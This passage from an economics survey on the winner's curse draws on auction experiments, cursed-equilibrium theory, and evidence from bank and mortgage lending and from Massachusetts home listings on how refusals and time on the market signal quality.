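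Experienced managers from construction firms also did no better than students in laboratory auctions. In early auctions of American offshore oil leases, the winners lost money on average when there were seven or more bidders. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau, who found this, favored the explanation that firms may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then met more, since most tracts drew fewer than six bids. Kagel and Levin stress that field data can rarely separate this explanation from the winner's curse, which is why they turned to the laboratory. Their groups had at most seven bidders, so the experiments test how people bid but not whether the price converges to the common value.

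### Neglecting what others' behaviour reveals

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin formally described the mistake in 2005. A "cursed" player knows how often other people take each action and how likely each state of the world is, but treats the two as unrelated. In an auction, she knows roughly how high her rivals bid but overlooks that they bid less when the object is worth less.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) applies this idea to a 1997 experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel. Two bidders each get a reading between 1 and 4, with every reading equally likely, and the object is worth the sum of the two readings. The winner pays the other's bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with reading x bids 2x, as if her rival had the same reading. A cursed bidder adds her rival's average reading to her own and bids x + 2.5. She bids this however she expects her rival to bid,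 so the prediction doesn't require people to have learned how others bid.

Avery and Kagel estimated that beginners bid 1.13x + 2.64 and experienced bidders 1.34x + 1.99. The next table gives the bids for a low and a high reading.

| Reading | Equilibrium | Cursed | Beginners | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The beginners' bids are statistically consistent with the cursed rule but not with the equilibrium rule. The experienced bidders' bids fit neither rule exactly. Cohen and Li consider them closer to the cursed rule, which is clearly true at low readings, but at high readings the bids in the table are closer to equilibrium.

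A variant of the experiment gave one bidder an extra 1 for winning. In equilibrium this small advantage is enough for the favoured bidder to win every time, because the other bidder realises that she herself would win only when the object was worth little. If bidders were cursed, the favoured bidder would win 78% of the time. In the experiment, she won between 62% and 71% of the auctions.

Excitement about winning might also make people overbid, but it would not explain why the same neglect can make them bid too little. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman showed this in 1994 with a buyer who makes a single offer for a company. The company is worth 1.5 times as much to her as to its owner, and only he knows its value. When its value to him is equally likely to be anything from 0.50 to 1.00, her best offer is 1.00, since owners of better companies accept only higher offers. A cursed buyer ignores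 that and offers 0.81, and the people in the experiment offered even less. When the range ran from 1.50 to 6.00, the best offer was 3.00 and the cursed one 3.56, and people offered more than 3.56.

However, neglect may be weaker for assets like the one in the running case. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with auctions in which bidders are uncertain about the probability that an asset pays out, as with a High or Low asset. People bid even more than cursed bidders would in the ordinary auctions. But they bid less than the equilibrium in the probability auctions, so winners were less prone to overpay.

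### What neglect would do to a large market

If buyers are fully cursed, the theorems' predictions change in ways that depend on how the asset is sold. The figures below are calculations for the running case and for the finer signals used earlier for auctions.

In a large auction of one object where the winner pays the second-highest bid, cursed bidders each bid their own estimate of the value, and the two highest signals are both close to the top of the range. With 101 bidders, the typical price is 0.792 for a Low asset and 0.798 for a High one. As more bidders join, both prices approach 0.8, although the average asset is worth 0.5. An observer could learn about the asset's value from the price only if they knew the bidding rule and could trust the third decimal place.

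Unbounded good news lets the auction price reveal the asset's value when bidders reason correctly, but here it makes the price less informative. With the bell-curve readings, some bidder in a large crowd almost always has a very high reading, even if the asset is Low. With 10,000 bidders, a Low asset sells for about 0.96 and a High one for about 0.98, and both prices approach 1 as the number of bidders grows.

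Prices reveal quality better when many objects are auctioned. In the earlier example with 101 bidders and 50 objects, cursed bidders would pay about 0.33 for a Low asset and about 0.70 for a High one, whereas equilibrium prices are close to 0 and 1. An onlooker could still use these wrong prices to tell the two qualities apart almost without error, because bids still rise with signals and the middle signal is as informative as before.

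In a market of private offers, a cursed buyer ignores the fact that being visited is itself bad news about the asset. At a reservation price of 0.6, she always buys after a good verdict because she puts the probability of High at 0.8. Equilibrium buyers do the same when there are up to four of them. With ten cursed buyers, total surplus is −0.068. In a very large market, every asset sells, so a sale reveals nothing about quality, and total surplus is −0.1 because the average asset is worth less than the price. Akkar's proof that private signals can't leave the market worse off than no signals doesn't apply here, because it assumes that buyers give their best replies. At a price of 0.2, nearly everything sells in a large market even when buyers account for the bad news, so ignoring it does no extra harm in the limit.

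None of the experiments described here puts people in the position of these private buyers, who have one verdict and don't know how many refusals came before it. Cohen and Li think it plausible that people neglect less when they reason about events they have observed than about hypothetical ones. The private buyer falls between the two cases, since she observes the visit but has to imagine the refusals.

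### Borrowers whom other lenders refused

*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models this problem for banks that each test loan applicants imperfectly and independently. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average successful applicant becomes less creditworthy. Adding buyers has the same effect in the running case.

Shaffer, in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, tested the idea with data on individual banks and found that new banks, and banks in more competitive markets, wrote off more of their loans. Both patterns are consistent with these banks lending to applicants whom other banks had refused. They would also appear if new banks were worse at judging borrowers, or if competition pushed banks into riskier business. Akkar cites the British bank HBOS, whose collapse regulators blamed partly on its lending to borrowers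 that better-established banks had turned away.

The best evidence that repeated refusals are a bad sign comes from American mortgages. When a lender checks an applicant's credit report, the credit bureau records an inquiry. To let borrowers shop around, the bureaus don't show a lender recent applications made elsewhere. A lender therefore knows little more about earlier refusals than Akkar's buyers do. *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) uses the inquiry records, including those that lenders couldn't see at the time. It covers 1.3 million mortgages and 3.26 million applications from a large government-sponsored company, and counts inquiries in the 45 days before the final application.

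Borrowers with five inquiries were about 49% more likely to default in a given year than borrowers with one, after allowing for credit scores, debts, income and other facts on file. Applicants with more inquiries were also approved less often. Interest rates fell only up to about three inquiries and then rose, whereas ordinary shopping should lead to cheaper loans. Agarwal and colleagues argue that borrowers who expect refusals accept expensive offers because they can't count on getting another.

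Lenders approved about 98.5% of applications from one group of borrowers, and within that group, those who searched more paid lower rates. If inquiries were only a proxy for some flaw that lenders could see and charge for, rates in this group should have risen with search, as they did for everyone else.

Agarwal and colleagues fit a model with two types of borrower and estimate that lenders approve good applicants essentially always and bad ones 19.3% of the time. An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5, close to the ratio of 4 for a good verdict, and a refusal proves that the borrower is bad. In theory this combination is unhelpful, because the evidence from an approval is bounded and the next lender never sees a refusal. The model also assumes that everyone keeps applying until a lender approves them, so every bad borrower ends up with a loan.

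I would not rely on the 19.3% figure. The model estimates that about three-quarters of borrowers are bad and that each bad borrower needs five applications on average. If so, lenders should approve only about a quarter of all applications, but in the sample they approved 87%. The estimates also depend on the inquiry counts. When Agarwal and colleagues allow for errors in those counts, the gap between good and bad borrowers' chances of approval shrinks from 0.81 to between 0.52 and 0.60. The link between searching and default doesn't depend on the model.

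None of this shows whether lenders allow for other lenders' refusals, which they can't see. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene describe banks that do. In a downturn, banks refuse more applicants, who stay in the market, so each bank tightens its standards further to avoid them. Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht (2015), in *The Winner's Curse*, report behavior closer to that seen in the laboratory, with German banks lending too optimistically and later suffering abnormal write-offs.

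*Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness* tries to explain why new and small American businesses get cheaper and more plentiful loans where a few banks dominate. In its model, when there are more banks, winning a customer is a stronger sign that the borrower is a poor risk. Each bank then screens fewer projects, and the number of banks actively competing for loans can fall. This happens only if screening costs are low, and the lending pattern alone doesn't rule out other explanations.

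### Houses that look new to the market

Sellers like to hide how long a house has been for sale because buyers take a slow sale as a bad sign. Akkar cites recent advice from the estate agency RE/MAX that relisting a stale property to make it look fresh does no harm. In Massachusetts, relisting used to reset the recorded number of days on the market to zero. On 1 April 2006, without warning sellers, the main listing service began to show the cumulative number of days, while neighbouring Rhode Island kept the old rule.

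One Massachusetts house first went on sale in February 2005 for $379,900. Its owner relisted it three times, and it sold in October 2006 for $300,000. The final listing showed 625 days on the market under the new rule, when it would have shown 225 under the old one.

Tucker, Zhang and Zhu (2013), in *Days on market and home sales*, compared houses in 20 towns along the border between Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The most useful were those already for sale when the rule changed, because their owners had set asking prices without expecting the change. Among these, Massachusetts houses that turned out to have been on the market longer than similar houses in their town sold for $20,000 to $32,000 less than comparable houses in Rhode Island.

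Buyers seem to have read the number sensibly. The penalty was concentrated in towns with older houses or a higher risk of flooding, where hidden defects are more likely. It was also concentrated in towns where houses usually sold quickly and a slow sale was therefore a stronger warning.

Buyers apparently did not realize that the old numbers were unreliable. If they had known about relisting, they would already have marked down every seemingly fresh house a little, and the new rule would have raised the price of fresh houses by enough to offset the fall in the price of stale ones. Instead, the gain for fresh houses was smaller and statistically weaker, and the Massachusetts houses affected by the change sold for about $16,000 less on average. This closely parallels Kagel and Levin's larger laboratory auctions, where accurate public information also lowered prices by correcting bidders who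 had been too optimistic.

A postal survey of owners weakly supports this reading. The researchers delivered 4,140 letters and received 43 replies, or about 1%. Of those 43 people, 27 knew that relisting reset the count.

After the rule change, Massachusetts sellers cut their initial asking prices by about $16,000 relative to those in Rhode Island, presumably to sell before the count grew. In towns where buyers could look up old asking prices online, the estimates instead imply a rise of about $5,000. Taylor's theory of time on the market predicts this difference.

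Tucker and colleagues also found that the displayed time on the market had no significant effect on whether a house sold, so the study provides no evidence that total surplus rose or fell.
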